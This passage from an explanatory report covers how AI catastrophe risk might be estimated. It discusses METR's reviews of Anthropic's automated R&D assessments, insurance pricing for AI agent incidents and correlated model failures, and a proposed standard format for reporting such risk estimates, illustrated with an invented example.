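METR has had similar doubts about Anthropic's assessments of automated research and development, the risk that AI speeds up technical progress faster than society can manage. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the February assessment did not adequately support its "very low" rating. With much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, so even a correct low estimate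 may soon be out of date.

### How insurers approach the problem

Insurers need to know both the number of incidents per unit of use and the loss per incident, and for AI the first may be falling while the second rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents' accuracy and alignment have improved on published benchmarks, which should mean fewer incidents per use. But the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe. The examples from 2022 involved chatbots inventing refund policies, and by 2025 they included incidents that led to wrongful-death lawsuits.

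If incidents fall from 10 to 5 per million tasks while the average loss per incident rises from $20,000 to $60,000, the expected loss per million tasks rises from $200,000 to $300,000. An insurer that looked only at the number of incidents would halve its price when it should raise it by 50%.

Insurers usually offer limited cover at first, then expand it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues expect this to work poorly for AI agents, because the length of tasks they can complete is doubling about every four months. After a year of collecting claims, an insurer would be covering agents that can complete tasks eight times as long. Trout and colleagues propose using scores from performance tests when setting prices, much as cyber insurers use tests in which hired hackers attack a client's network. Insurers would still have to check whether better scores lead to fewer claims. Experts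 at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought benchmarks were better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how often it causes harm.

Claims data can also miss losses that hit many customers at once. Three companies supply the AI models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty model could affect a large share of an insurer's clients. An insurer that covers 3,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, expects about 30 claims and would seldom see more than 45. But suppose 1,000 of those firms use the same AI model, which also has a 1% chance each year of a defect that harms them all. There is a 90% chance that no such defect occurs in ten years, and a loss model that left out this risk would then pass a backtest on those years' claims.

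Ordinary cyber and liability policies currently carry most of this risk without mentioning or pricing it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database and to encourage or require a structured technical investigation before settling major claims. Those investigations could provide detailed records of severe incidents, which are the data most needed for estimating risk.

### A format for reporting the estimate

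Readers can judge an estimate only if they know what it depends on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. A fixed format, shown below for the invented estimate, would make such claims easier to check.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AI-assisted thefts and extortions costing at least $1 billion each, next year |
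| Estimate | 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years |
| Range | 0.005 to 0.15 if one assumption fails, 0.001 to 0.46 if several fail together |
| Data used | 1,000 incidents of at least $100,000, over four years, from one database |
| Highest severity observed | $60 million, about one-seventeenth of the forecast level |
| Assumptions | The six in the sensitivity table, each with the estimate if it fails |
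| Test results | Predicted 10 losses above $10 million and found 8; predicted 570 incidents in the fourth year and found 400; a scenario model for one kind of attack gave 0.02 |
| Permitted uses | Ranking safeguards, spotting trends in losses up to about $10 million, setting a provisional lower bound |
| Uses it can't support | Showing that risk is below a limit, declaring a model safe, setting the price of cover above $1 billion, forecasting mass-casualty attacks |
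| Update when | A much more capable model appears, attackers adopt a new method, or detection changes |

The last row follows the workshop, where participants generally preferred updates prompted by new evidence to updates on a fixed schedule alone.

The lower bound of 0.001 a year applies to AI catastrophes of all kinds combined, because other kinds of attack can only add to the total. It is provisional because it fails if thefts and extortions can never reach $1 billion.

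The estimate may be used to rank safeguards because the ranking can be reliable even when the estimate isn't. Suppose one safeguard would prevent half of all incidents, and another would cut the loss from each incident by 70%. The first halves the frequency of billion-dollar losses at any tail index. The second cuts it by 66% if the index is 0.9 and by 73% if it is 1.1. The second is better at both values, although the estimate differs more than sixfold between them. The ranking would reverse only if the index were below about 0.58.

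The same estimate can't show whether the risk is below a limit such as one catastrophe in 100 years, because that limit, 0.01 a year, is inside both reported ranges. Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about limits may need conservative assumptions and upper bounds. The upper end of the range here covers only theft and extortion, so a regulator would need to add separate upper bounds for other cyberattacks and for biological weapons before comparing the total with the limit.
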